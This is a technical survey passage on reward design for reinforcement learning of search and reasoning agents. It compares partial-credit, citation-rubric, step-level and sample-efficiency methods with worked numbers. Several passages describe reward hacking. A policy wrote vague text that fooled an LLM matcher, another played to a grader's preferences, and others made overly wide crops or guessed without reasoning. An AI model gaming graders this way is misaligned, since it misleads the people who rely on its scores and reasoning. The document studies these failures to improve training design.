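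Word overlap scores only the final answer, so it gives no credit for progress that a failed search made before it went wrong. Search agents often train on synthetic questions, which a program makes harder by replacing names with descriptions. One such question asks who directed a 1997 film whose star won the Best Actor award for *The Revenant*. To answer it, the policy has to identify Leonardo DiCaprio and then *Titanic*. The program records these hidden entities, but most training methods discard them.

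Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, use the records to reward near misses. Their method, E-GRPO, works as follows:

1. It counts the share m of the hidden entities that a rollout names in its reasoning.
2. It divides m by the highest share in the group.
3. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.3 times this ratio.
4. Output that is badly formatted or too long earns 0.

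Before training, the researchers checked whether finding entities correlates with answering correctly. They sampled eight rollouts per question. Correct rollouts named more entities on average than incorrect ones for 1,939 questions, and fewer for 487. This supports using entities as a sign of progress, although it doesn't show that rewarding them will produce more correct answers.

The method counts an entity only if its exact name appears in the model's own reasoning. Search results often contain the right name even when the model doesn't use it, so counting names found there would reward luck. Zhao and colleagues also tried using a language model as the matcher, but the policy learned to write long, vaguely relevant passages that the matcher accepted even though they didn't name the entities.

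Suppose all eight rollouts fail on the *Titanic* question. Two name both entities and receive a reward of 0.3, two name only DiCaprio and receive 0.15, and four name neither and receive 0. Their advantages are +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90, respectively. A binary reward would have given no signal. But the +1.51 also applies to the tokens of the wrong final answer, so training reinforces the wrong director along with the good search.

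Because GRPO normalizes rewards within each group, a weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages in this group. The weight matters only when the group also contains a right answer, and a failure can still get a positive advantage then. For example, in a group with one right answer, one near miss with a reward of 0.3 and six answers with a reward of 0, the near miss gets an advantage of +0.41.

Dividing by the group's best share causes another problem. The best rollout gets the full 0.3 even if it names only one entity out of five, so a policy that has made little progress on a question can get as much reward as one that has nearly solved it.

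Zhao and colleagues compared E-GRPO with ordinary GRPO after the same supervised fine-tuning. A 7B model, trained and tested on a copy of Wikipedia, averaged 64.2% on seven question sets with E-GRPO, 61.4% with GRPO and 60.2% before reinforcement learning. On four sets of hard research questions, agents trained on the live web with E-GRPO beat those trained with GRPO by an average of 2.2 points for the 7B model and 0.9 for a 30B model. GAIA, one of those four sets, had only 103 questions, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

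The chance of at least one success in three attempts improved more in some cases. On GAIA, it rose from 44.7% to 51.5% for the 7B model, while GRPO left it unchanged. This would fit a policy that keeps exploring promising searches instead of settling early on one approach. Raising the weight of the partial credit from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered scores on most of the benchmarks.

### Credit for evidence behind right answers

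A policy can also reach the right answer without searching properly. In one training question, a long chain of clues leads through a Canadian city to a scenic road, and the question asks who took over the road. An agent trained with outcome rewards recognized the road from the last few clues and answered correctly, although it had wrongly guessed that the city was Ottawa instead of Kingston. A binary reward gives this rollout the same score as one in which the agent checks every clue.

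Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR) to tell these rollouts apart. Before training, a language model breaks each question into single facts, with placeholders for the hidden entities. The *Titanic* question becomes three facts: an actor won Best Actor for *The Revenant*, he starred in a 1997 film, and the answer directed that film. A judge model then checks each final response:

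1. The response must name every entity in the fact.
2. The pages it cites must support the fact with those names filled in.
3. The fact must connect to the final answer through other supported facts.

The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. If a response proves that DiCaprio won the award but never links him to the film, that fact doesn't count, because nothing connects it to the director. This stops the policy from earning credit for true but unrelated facts. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, so the policy can't raise its score by citing hundreds.

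Unlike E-GRPO, CaRR doesn't need a record of the correct hidden entities, because it relies on a judge model to check the names that the response gives. In a human review of 164 facts from ten rollouts, the judge was right about whether a fact was supported 95.1% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues combine the rubric score with the outcome in a method called C-GRPO. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ρ is the rollout's rubric score divided by the highest in its group, the reward is

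$$R = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\, o\, \rho$$

They set α to 0.3. The table compares the result with E-GRPO.

| Rollout | E-GRPO | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no entities named | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, as many entities named as in any rollout | 0.30 | 0 |
| Right, no fact passes the checks | 1 | 0.70 |
| Right, half the group's best rubric score | 1 | 0.85 |
| Right, the group's best rubric score | 1 | 1 |

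C-GRPO also changes the objective, but it gives no reward for good evidence without a right answer, so the policy can't gain from near misses. The policy can still trade some accuracy for evidence. A strategy with the best rubric score receives more reward than one with half that score, as long as it gives at least 85% as many right answers as the other. This may be a reasonable trade for a policy that should cite its sources.

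### How the two methods compare

Zhang and colleagues trained a 4B and a 30B model with each method, starting from the same supervised model and using the same 2,234 questions. During reinforcement learning, the agents could use up to 64,000 tokens per rollout. They then took four benchmarks of hard search questions with that limit and again with 128,000 tokens. These are the average scores, in percent:

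| Training | 4B, 64k | 4B, 128k | 30B, 64k | 30B, 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 22.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 27.8 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| E-GRPO | 28.5 | 30.5 | 33.7 | 38.4 |
| C-GRPO | 32.8 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 43.0 |

C-GRPO scored highest in every column and on each benchmark separately. With the 64k limit, outcome-only training improved on the supervised starting point in every case. With the 128k limit, its average fell below the supervised starting point for both models. The 4B model dropped from 44.3% to 41.3% on xbench-DeepSearch and from 46.0% to 41.1% on GAIA. The 30B model dropped from 20.5% to 18.9% on BrowseComp and from 54.3% to 52.0% on xbench-DeepSearch.

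The likely reason is that outcome-only training taught the agents to stop early. They made fewer and fewer tool calls as training continued, whereas agents trained with C-GRPO made more after an initial decline. Shortcuts work well when the token limit is low, but they leave the extra 64,000 tokens unused. Doubling the limit raised the 4B model's average score by 7.4 points before reinforcement learning, by 0.9 after GRPO and by 3.8 after C-GRPO. Even the C-GRPO model therefore benefited less from a longer search than the supervised model did, perhaps because GRPO and C-GRPO both give zero reward to rollouts that run past the training limit.

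E-GRPO did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its original paper. It beat GRPO in three of the four columns but scored lower on BrowseComp with both models and both limits. Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method and had less reason to tune E-GRPO. But the gains in the original paper were also small for a 30B model, so the two papers disagree less than they first seem to.

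Zhang and colleagues tested partial credit for failures more directly in an ablation on the 4B model, where they gave the rubric bonus to every rollout instead of only the correct ones. The average score with the 128k limit fell from 36.6% to 27.1%, below both GRPO and the supervised model that training started from. They explain that wrong rollouts got positive advantages whenever a group had few correct ones, which happened often early in training. The bonus for finding the right paper in *ATTRICITE* may have done harm in the same way.

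Without a check that the facts connect to the answer, the average fell to 31.9%, as the agents learned to find entities that matched individual facts but were unrelated to the answer.

It is more certain that C-GRPO leads than by how much. With α at 0.1, the 4B model averaged 30.8%, about two points above GRPO, and with α at 0.5 it averaged 32.4%. If Zhang and colleagues picked 0.3 because it did best on these benchmarks, the lead is somewhat inflated. But models trained with C-GRPO also wrote better long research reports than those trained with the other methods on a separate benchmark, where the 30B model scored 42.0 with C-GRPO, 39.3 with GRPO and 36.1 with E-GRPO.

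### Lucky successes and groups with no success

C-GRPO reduces the reward for a right answer reached by a shortcut, but training can still reinforce the shortcut. Suppose a group has four wrong answers, two right answers with half the best rubric score, and two right answers with the best score. Their advantages are −0.99, +0.83 and +1.15, respectively, so training reinforces the shortcuts, but less than the careful searches. If a shortcut produces the only right answer in a group of eight, its advantage is +2.65, the same as under a binary reward.

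The correction is strongest when all eight answers are right. If four score 0.85 and four score 1, the first four get −1 and the others get +1, whereas a binary reward would give no signal. With CaRR, the policy therefore learns most about evidence from questions it already answers well.

When all eight answers are wrong, the outcome term multiplies every rubric score by zero, so the rewards are identical and again give GRPO no learning signal. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight, the same as with a plain binary reward. E-GRPO can provide a signal in those groups, at the risk of reinforcing wrong answers. CaRR needs another way to produce correct answers early in training, so Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on 832 successful searches by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The models then answered correctly often enough for reinforcement learning to start.

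## Rewarding single steps of reasoning and search

Even with partial credit, each rollout gets a single reward, so GRPO applies the same advantage to all its tokens. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a rollout helped and which did harm. Designers can approach it by scoring each sentence or search separately.

Suppose half the rollouts in a group answer the hip question correctly, so right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. One of the wrong rollouts has four steps:

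| Step | True? | Advantage from the outcome | Advantage from step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The guideline covers older adults with a broken hip | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| 2. It sets a time limit that starts at admission | Yes | −1 | +1 |
| 3. The limit is a week | No | −1 | −1 |
| 4. Answer: "within a week" | No | −1 | −1 |

The outcome reward makes the two true steps less likely along with the false ones. In another rollout, the model misreads the limit as 72 hours, then miscounts 72 hours as two days, and so answers correctly. Every step gets +1, so training reinforces both mistakes.

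Some of this error averages out over many rollouts. If 60% of the rollouts that contain step 1 succeed, that step gets +1 in those and −1 in the rest, or +0.2 on average. But it takes about 100 such rollouts before the average is two standard errors above zero, whereas an accurate step label gives the right sign every time.

Averaging over rollouts doesn't correct a false statement that has no effect on the answer. A wrong remark about anaesthesia appears equally often in rollouts with right and wrong answers, so its average advantage is zero and training doesn't discourage it. Step rewards might teach the policy to answer correctly with fewer rollouts. They can also make the intermediate statements true, whereas an outcome reward doesn't measure whether they are.

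### Step labels in mathematics

Step labels became well known through work on mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how Lightman and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark each step of a model's solutions as right or wrong. They then trained a verifier, a second model that rates solutions, to predict these marks. It performed about 8% better than a verifier trained only on whether the final answer was right, an improvement that would otherwise have required an estimated eight times as much training compute.

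That comparison is only about judging finished solutions, so it doesn't show that a policy learns faster when its reward includes step labels. Human labels are also expensive. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) lists several later methods that replace them with automatic estimates. These methods have the model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it succeeds.

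### A theorem about variance

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that outcome rewards make reasoning models hallucinate more. Their first theorem concerns the gradient from a single rollout with a binary reward. With probability p the answer is right and the gradient is a vector v, the direction that makes this answer more likely. Otherwise the gradient is zero. Its mean is therefore pv, and its variance is

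$$p(1-p)\,\|v\|^2$$

Li and Ng call this variance extremely high when p is small, but p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as p does. The variance is high only relative to the square of the mean:

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\|v\|^2}{p^2\,\|v\|^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 999 at 0.001, which restates the signal-to-noise lemma of Song and colleagues. The theorem assumes that every success has the same gradient and that the algorithm subtracts no baseline. It explains why learning is slow on hard questions, but not why a model would make more false statements.

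Two further theorems are meant to supply that link. The first is that the policy must keep its outputs varied to find right answers, which raises the risk of hallucination. But a binary reward does not enforce variety, since a policy that gives the same right answer every time earns the maximum reward. The second is that a policy that always gives the same wrong answer gets no gradient. This is correct, and it is the familiar case of a group in which every rollout fails.

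The evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more is also mixed. DeepSeek-R1 answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which had less reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests. The lowest scores came from small models that learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs, so an outcome reward can't have caused those scores directly. One of them scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where the model chooses between two answers. Random guessing would score 50%, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no readable choice.

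### Checking each sentence

Li and Ng propose a method called factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), which works as follows:

1. It splits the policy's reasoning into sentences.
2. A verifier model compares each sentence with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. It scores the sentence 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. Filler such as "Wait" gets 0.
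3. The rollout's reward is one point for a right answer plus the average sentence score.
4. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages.
5. In a rollout with advantage A, the tokens of a supported sentence get +|A| and those of a contradicted sentence get −|A|. All other tokens keep A.

For supported and contradicted sentences, step 5 matches the *FARCA* rule with full weight on the verdict. It gives the two true steps in the hip example +1 even though the answer is wrong.

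The average in step 3 strongly affects the reward. A wrong answer earns 1 point if all its sentences have support, while a right answer earns only 0.75 if its sentences average −0.25. The policy can therefore gain more from safe reasoning than from answering correctly.

Step 5 can also reinforce a supported sentence more strongly in a wrong rollout than in a right one. If seven of eight rollouts are right, and the sentence scores in the reward are ignored, the advantage is +0.38 for each right rollout and −2.65 for the wrong one. A supported sentence then gets +0.38 in a right rollout and +2.65 in the wrong one, which is seven times as much.

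Li and Ng argue that step 5 also gives the policy a signal when its answer is wrong, so that it can correct a confident mistake. But when every answer in a group is wrong, any signal has to come from differences in the average sentence score. If the averages are also equal, A is zero and changing its sign does nothing. If the policy never samples the right answer, reinforcing true sentences can help only indirectly, by making a right answer more likely to follow them.

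They trained three models on 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence and 8,000 mathematics problems that used ordinary outcome rewards. These are the scores before and after, in percent:

| Model | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.7 → 67.1 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

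All three models started below chance on HaluEval, so part of their gain there may come from learning to state a clear choice. Much of the gain on MATH-500 probably comes from training on the mathematics problems. Ordinary GRPO could have produced both effects.

Li and Ng's comparison with GRPO on the same data, using Qwen2.5-7B, is a better test. On HaluEval and MATH-500, FSPO scored higher than GRPO with the answer reward alone throughout training. It also scored higher than a version of GRPO that added the average sentence score to the reward but left out step 5. This suggests that assigning credit to individual sentences has a benefit beyond that of a denser reward. The learning curves compare equal numbers of training steps, and so presumably about equal numbers of rollouts, but FSPO needs many more verifier calls per rollout than GRPO with the answer reward alone.

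HaluEval accuracy improved as the number of questions with evidence increased to 2,000, but it was lower with 4,000 and 8,000 than with 2,000.

### Scoring the turns of a search

A search agent's rollout has natural steps, since it alternates between thinking, searching and reading. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, check three of the transitions:

- Whether each query follows from the thought before it.
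- Whether the thought after a search uses the passages that came back.
- Whether the last thought supports the final answer.

They applied these checks to agents trained only on outcomes, including *Search-R1*. On HotpotQA, 82% of *Search-R1*'s queries followed from the thought before them, but only 56% of its thoughts properly used the passages it had just retrieved.

A version of *Search-R1* with an added reward for correct formatting had slightly higher accuracy but much worse reasoning, which measuring accuracy alone would have missed. After a search, it often repeated what information was missing and searched again without discussing the results. When it ran out of turns, it gave an answer that didn't appear in its last thought.

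Xu and colleagues then trained a model with a framework called VERITAS. The reward is one point for an exact match, plus 0.05 times a score for using the passages and 0.02 times a score for the last thought. They left out the check on queries because *Search-R1* already did well on it. A 14-billion-parameter grader judges whether thoughts use the passages. It was trained on 24,000 verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. A simple program checks whether the last thought contains the answer.

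These are averages over seven question sets, for the same 7B model trained with PPO:

| Reward | Exact match | Thoughts that use the passages | Last thought contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% |
| Outcome and format | 43.6% | 36.3% | 15.0% |
| Outcome and use of passages | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% |
| Outcome and last thought | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| All three VERITAS terms | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% |

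The reward for using passages raised accuracy on all seven sets. Three more runs with different random seeds gave 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the gain over outcome-only training is small but probably real.

Xu and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning leads to better answers, but their results for individual question sets don't support this very well. Accuracy rose most on 2Wiki, from 38.1% to 42.3%, although the share of thoughts that used the passages barely changed (34.9% to 35.4%). On Natural Questions, that share rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but accuracy rose by less than half a point. The same grader supplied both the reward and the scores in the third column, so some of the improvement in those scores may come from the model learning what this grader accepts.

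The timing of the rewards also mattered. The runs in the table used only the outcome reward for the first epoch and then phased in the other terms. When the passage reward was on from the start, 76.6% of thoughts used the passages, but accuracy was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. The researchers describe this as reward hacking, because the policy settled on what the grader rewarded before it had explored different ways to search. Accuracy was still no lower than with outcome-only training, so a designer who cares mainly about grounded reasoning might accept the lower figure after checking the reasoning with a different grader.

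VERITAS checks individual turns but adds their scores into one reward for the whole rollout. PPO's value network can still assign different advantages to different tokens, but GRPO would give every token in the rollout the same advantage. In groups where every answer is wrong, GRPO's normalization would also cancel the small weights on the turn scores, as it could with the search bonus in *ATTRICITE*.

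### Citing part of a page

*MCite-RL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a step reward with a final reward for a model that cites regions of a page image. The model retrieves a page, crops it to narrow down the evidence, then answers and draws a box around its source. The step reward is the share of the correct region that the last crop contains. The final citation reward is the area where the model's box overlaps the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

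If the correct region takes up a tenth of the page, a crop of the whole page gets the full step reward of 1. Citing the whole page as the source gets only 0.1 in the final reward. The ablation on a 7B model shows why the second check matters:

| Rewards | Right answers | Citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.0% | 36.1% |
| No step reward | 57.6% | 34.5% |
| No final citation reward | 54.0% | 13.2% |
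| Neither citation reward | 54.2% | 20.6% |

With only the step reward, citations were worse than with no citation reward, because the model learned to make very wide crops. Adding the step reward to the final reward improved citations by 1.6 points on this document collection and by 7.0 and 3.7 points on two others. A 3B model gained 1.2 and 9.4 points on the first two collections and lost 0.7 on the third. The step reward therefore usually helps when the final reward limits how the model can exploit it.

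### Scoring a step by what it contributes

All of these methods need a reference or a grader for the steps. A designer can instead estimate how much each step changes the chance of a right answer, by sampling many continuations from before and after it. In the four-step example, the estimates might be:

| Point in the rollout | Chance of a right answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | – |
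| After step 1 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| After step 2 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| After step 3 | 0.05 | −0.65 |
| After step 4 | 0 | −0.05 |

The change in the chance of answering correctly can also be used to score search turns, since a query that retrieves the right guideline raises that chance. Jia and colleagues prove that using this change as the step reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The changes add up to the outcome minus the starting chance, so this is a potential-based reward. As with other potential-based rewards, the total would cancel in GRPO, so the reward helps only if the algorithm credits each step separately.

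They also prove that rewarding each step with the chance itself, without subtracting the earlier value, can make a worse policy look best. The failed rollout above would earn 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.35 points, while a rollout that gave the right answer in one step would earn 1.

The estimates take a lot of compute. Telling a 0.70 chance of success from a 0.60 chance with reasonable confidence takes about 180 continuations from each point. If the policy fails every time from every point, all the changes are zero, so the method doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards.

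It also rewards steps for being useful rather than true. The rollout that misread the limit as 72 hours would be more likely to reach the right answer if it then miscounted 72 hours as two days, so that mistake would get a positive score. A check against evidence or arithmetic would penalize it.

### When outcome data are enough

Jia and colleagues also question whether step labels are needed at all. They consider a fixed set of n rollouts, each with H steps and one total score, and look for a step reward whose sums match these totals as closely as possible. With probability 1 − δ, the fitted reward misjudges the average score of a new policy by at most about

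$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the policy that produced the data did so. A designer could use the fitted reward in any method that needs step rewards, so outcome data can replace step labels. The n this bound requires for a fixed error grows only polynomially with H, but it grows with H³, so going from one step to ten multiplies it by 1,000.

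The larger problem is C. Suppose each of 20 steps has two options, and the old policy chose evenly between them while the new one always takes the first. If both options lead to the same next state, each first option is only twice as common under the new policy, so C is 2. But the full sequence of first options is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as common.

When a language model writes text, the state is everything it has written so far, so different sequences never lead to the same state. C therefore also reaches a million by the last step. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that, at the token level, coverage of single steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole rollouts. Their result is more reassuring for robots, which can reach the same position by many routes.

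Good coverage also requires data that already contain successes. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compare this result with their base model barrier, which they call computational rather than statistical. Even with a perfect reward model learned from outcome data, the policy could need exponentially many queries to find an answer worth rewarding. Their favorable result for step rewards relies on the demanding assumption that every step label is correct, and they leave open how to learn such labels efficiently.

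Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that collects its own rollouts. They find an algorithm that needs only polynomially many rollouts when a related measure of coverage is small. But they also construct a two-step task in which the number of samples needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d, the number of parameters in the reward. With step rewards, known algorithms need only about d²/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy. Outcome rewards can therefore be inefficient even when rollouts are short.

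None of these theorems describes GRPO on a real language model, so they don't show how much step rewards would improve efficiency in practice. They also address only efficiency. If the outcome is the same whether or not the remark about anaesthesia is true, no amount of outcome data can reveal that it is false, so a designer who wants true intermediate statements has to check them directly.

### What step rewards cost

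If each of eight rollouts has 20 sentences, checking every sentence takes 160 checks, compared with eight for an outcome reward. VERITAS needs fewer because it checks only a few transitions, but its grader is still twice the size of the policy.

Step labels can also be systematically wrong. Xu and colleagues used two methods to measure how often *Search-R1*'s last thought supported its answer on HotpotQA. Searching for the answer's exact words found support in 77% of cases, while a model trained to detect entailment found it in 46%. They rejected the entailment model because it often failed on short answers. Random errors of this size would mostly slow learning, but consistent errors would teach the policy to write reasoning in whatever form the grader recognizes.

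The policy can exploit an accurate grader too. Under FSPO's average, a rollout with two supported and two contradicted sentences scores 0, and copying six sentences from the evidence raises the score to 0.6. Li and Ng found that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so their models don't seem to have padded their responses much. In VERITAS, the last thought passes if it contains the answer, even when nothing before it explains why. Giving credit for evidence only when the answer is right, as C-GRPO does, limits the gain from such tricks but loses the signal from failed rollouts.

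This kind of training may also lead readers to trust a model's reasoning more than they should. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal what produced its answer. A grader that reads the text can check whether a thought agrees with the retrieved passages, but not whether the policy used that thought to reach its answer.

Measuring training efficiency requires comparing step rewards with outcome-only training at equal total compute. The FSPO, VERITAS and *MCite-RL* experiments don't test what outcome-only training would achieve if it used the step grader's compute for additional rollouts. Larger groups more often contain both correct and incorrect rollouts, so the extra rollouts might recover some of the advantage that these papers attribute to step rewards.

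## Getting more learning from the same number of samples

Partial credit and step rewards change the reward, and each gives the policy something new to exploit. A designer can instead keep the same definition of success and change which rollouts the policy produces or how much each one counts in the update. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from mathematics, code and puzzles. In those domains a policy can reason its way to an answer it didn't have at the start, but it can't work out the date of a trial it has never read about.

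### What 8,000 rollouts buy

The usual way to raise a very low pass rate is a supervised warm start, which means fine-tuning the policy on examples of good rollouts before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose this raises the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.05. The designer then spends 8,000 rollouts, in 1,000 groups of eight:

| | No warm start, p = 0.001 | After a warm start, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
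| Successes | 8 | 400 |
| Mixed groups | 8 | 337 |
| Wrong answers accepted by a grader that passes 1% of them | 80 | 76 |
| Grader calls, one per rollout | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Grader calls, ten claims per rollout | 80,000 | 80,000 |

The warm start cuts the share of rewards that go to wrong answers from about ten in eleven to about one in six, so the third row matters as much as the first.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues used 832 successful searches by a stronger model as examples. If such a model succeeds once in five attempts, 832 successes take 4,160 attempts, all of which need grading. If each attempt takes ten times as much compute as one of the policy's own rollouts, generating the examples is equivalent to 41,600 rollouts, or five times the reinforcement learning budget. With reinforcement learning included, the total is equivalent to 49,600 rollouts, plus a short supervised run. The unprepared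 policy would need far more, about 338,000 rollouts, to produce 337 mixed groups. It also can't supply the examples itself, because 832 successes at a pass rate of 0.001 would take 832,000 rollouts.

A warm start helps most when the policy fails because it lacks a skill, such as writing queries or formatting citations. Zhang, Lv and colleagues' 4B agent averaged 22.8% on four sets of hard search questions after its warm start, and a binary reward works well at that success rate.

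### Choosing prompts by pass rate

Filtering groups after sampling saves the compute for their gradients, but not for generating and grading them. For example, say 100 of 1,000 prompts have a pass rate of 0.3 and the other 900 have a pass rate of 0.001. One pass in groups of eight takes 8,000 rollouts and gives about 101 mixed groups. DAPO discards the other 899, but only after the policy has generated them and the grader has scored them.

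A designer can save rollouts by recording which prompts gave a signal on the first pass and using only those for the next nine. The ten passes then take about 15,300 rollouts and give about 900 mixed groups, or 17 rollouts per mixed group. Ten passes over every prompt take 80,000 rollouts, or 79 per mixed group. (Both counts ignore any improvement during training.) However, the shortcut drops 900 prompts from training. In the recall experiments by Yang, Zang and colleagues, most of the benefit of training came from questions that the model had failed 128 times, so a designer should occasionally put some of the discarded prompts back.

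*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDaPO, which chooses questions from each batch instead of using a fixed filter. It samples a group of rollouts for each question and gives the question a value based on its error rate and the policy's confidence. It then samples fresh rollouts for the highest-value questions, so each step needs two rounds of generation. A 1.5B mathematics model rose from 30.6% on MATH-500 before training to 71.5% after, but ordinary GRPO would account for much of that gain.

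Their diagnosis of GRPO may matter more for factual accuracy than their method does. As training went on, the policy became almost certain of its tokens in both correct and incorrect rollouts, and extra updates on solved questions mostly made it more confident. If the same happens with factual questions, training the policy on prompts it has already mastered would make its remaining errors harder to detect.

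Zhou and colleagues also warn that rollouts in a group fail in similar ways, which makes a success less likely than the formula for independent rollouts predicts. The warning applies only when a designer puts an average pass rate into the formula, because the formula is exact for a single prompt with separately sampled rollouts.

### Larger groups

With a fixed budget, larger groups mean fewer prompts. At p = 0.05, 8,000 rollouts produce 337 mixed groups in groups of eight, but 120 in groups of 64. The larger groups give a steadier estimate because they contain about three successes each. At p = 0.001, group size barely affects the number of mixed groups.

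Doubling the budget doesn't reliably help once models earn rewards often. In *Learning from Failures*, Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO for 500 steps on mathematics and on code. The models already averaged about 47% on both sets of benchmarks before training.

| Rollouts per step | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 128 prompts × 8 | 59.8 | 52.8 |
| 256 prompts × 8 | 59.7 | 52.6 |
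| 128 prompts × 16 | 61.1 | 50.1 |

Larger groups can help more if the algorithm uses them to give hard prompts more weight. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average pass rate, so raising a prompt's pass rate p from 0.001 to 0.011 counts no more than raising it from 0.500 to 0.510. Supervised training maximizes log p, whose gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so hard prompts get far more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) approximates this objective by dividing each advantage by the group's mean reward rather than its standard deviation. A single success in a group of eight then gets an advantage of 7, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. If four of the eight succeed, each success gets 1 under both methods.

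They prove that with N rollouts this rule follows, on average, the gradient of a truncated series for log p. Differentiating the series shows how much weight a prompt gets relative to ordinary reinforcement learning:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1} = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

Increasing the number of rollouts from eight to 1,024 raises the weight from 8 to 641 at p = 0.001, but leaves it at about 2 at p = 0.5. Extra rollouts therefore shift the objective towards hard prompts as well as reducing noise.

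The clearest test used image classification, where the model got one point for correctly naming what was in a photograph. With about 1,000 possible classes, random guessing has a pass rate of about 0.001. A standard policy gradient made no meaningful progress with 1,024 guesses per image, while Tajwar and colleagues' version, with enough guesses, closely tracked ordinary supervised training. The baseline was not GRPO, which already favors hard prompts to some extent because it divides by the standard deviation. Choosing from a fixed list of classes is also much simpler than writing an answer.

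### Hints for problems the policy always fails

When every rollout fails, the designer can make the prompt easier for the moment. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *GHPO*, do this with mathematics problems that come with worked solutions:

1. The policy attempts a problem eight times.
2. If at least one attempt succeeds, training continues as in GRPO.
3. If all eight fail, the software adds the first 25% of the worked solution to the prompt, and the policy tries again.
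4. Later in training, if problems still defeat the policy, the hint grows to 50% and then 75%.

For the first 20 steps there are no hints, because a policy that hasn't learned the answer format would appear to fail everything.

The method targets problems with pass rates near zero, and even late in training, about 60% of the problems in a batch needed a hint. If each of these takes a fresh group of eight rollouts, the average problem uses 12.8 rollouts instead of eight. A comparison with GRPO at equal numbers of training steps therefore favors hints.

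Trained on 18,300 problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 40.9% across six benchmarks with GRPO, 41.5% when it trained on easier problems first, and 42.2% when that curriculum also gave half the solution for every hard problem. GHPO reached 44.2%, with no hints at test time. It also reached 44.2% when trained on only the 8,890 medium problems, where GRPO got 39.8%. The hints made training more effective on both sets, but adding the harder problems brought GHPO no further gain. Some of the benchmarks are small, including one with 40 problems, where GHPO's ten-point lead over GRPO after training on the medium problems amounts to four problems.

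The argument for hints has a gap, since the update directly makes a good answer more likely only when the prompt includes the hint. Liu and colleagues assume that the improvement carries over to the original prompt, and their scores suggest that it does in mathematics, where the second half of a proof uses skills that other problems also need.

### Less weight on failures

*HPO* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) addresses groups in which a few rollouts succeed and most fail. Its method, hysteretic policy optimization, multiplies the advantage of every failure by a factor α between zero and one and leaves successes at full weight. It also omits the GRPO step that divides each rollout's loss by its length, which penalizes long wrong answers less per token than short ones. An adaptive version sets α to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a floor of 0.4.

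Having more failures than successes doesn't make failures dominate the update, contrary to the stated reason for the method, because each failure has a smaller weight. Without division by the standard deviation, a single success among eight rollouts gets +0.875 and each of the seven failures gets −0.125, so the failures together weigh as much as the success. Setting α = 0.4 reduces the failures' total from −0.875 to −0.35. This tilts the update towards successes, which might still help if many failed rollouts contain sound reasoning.

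The experiments do show that a moderate tilt works. A 1.5B model learned to find faults in 5G phone networks, after a supervised warm start:

| Weight on failures | Final reward | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.71 | 16 tokens |
| α = 0.6 | 0.83 | 653 tokens |
| α = 1 | 0.72 | 696 tokens |
| Adaptive | 0.84 | 686 tokens |
| GRPO | 0.73 | 729 tokens |

With no penalty for failure, the model stopped reasoning and guessed, which would be a problem in a model that should cite sources. The adaptive version reached a reward of 0.60 near step 1,000, about 200 steps earlier than the baselines.

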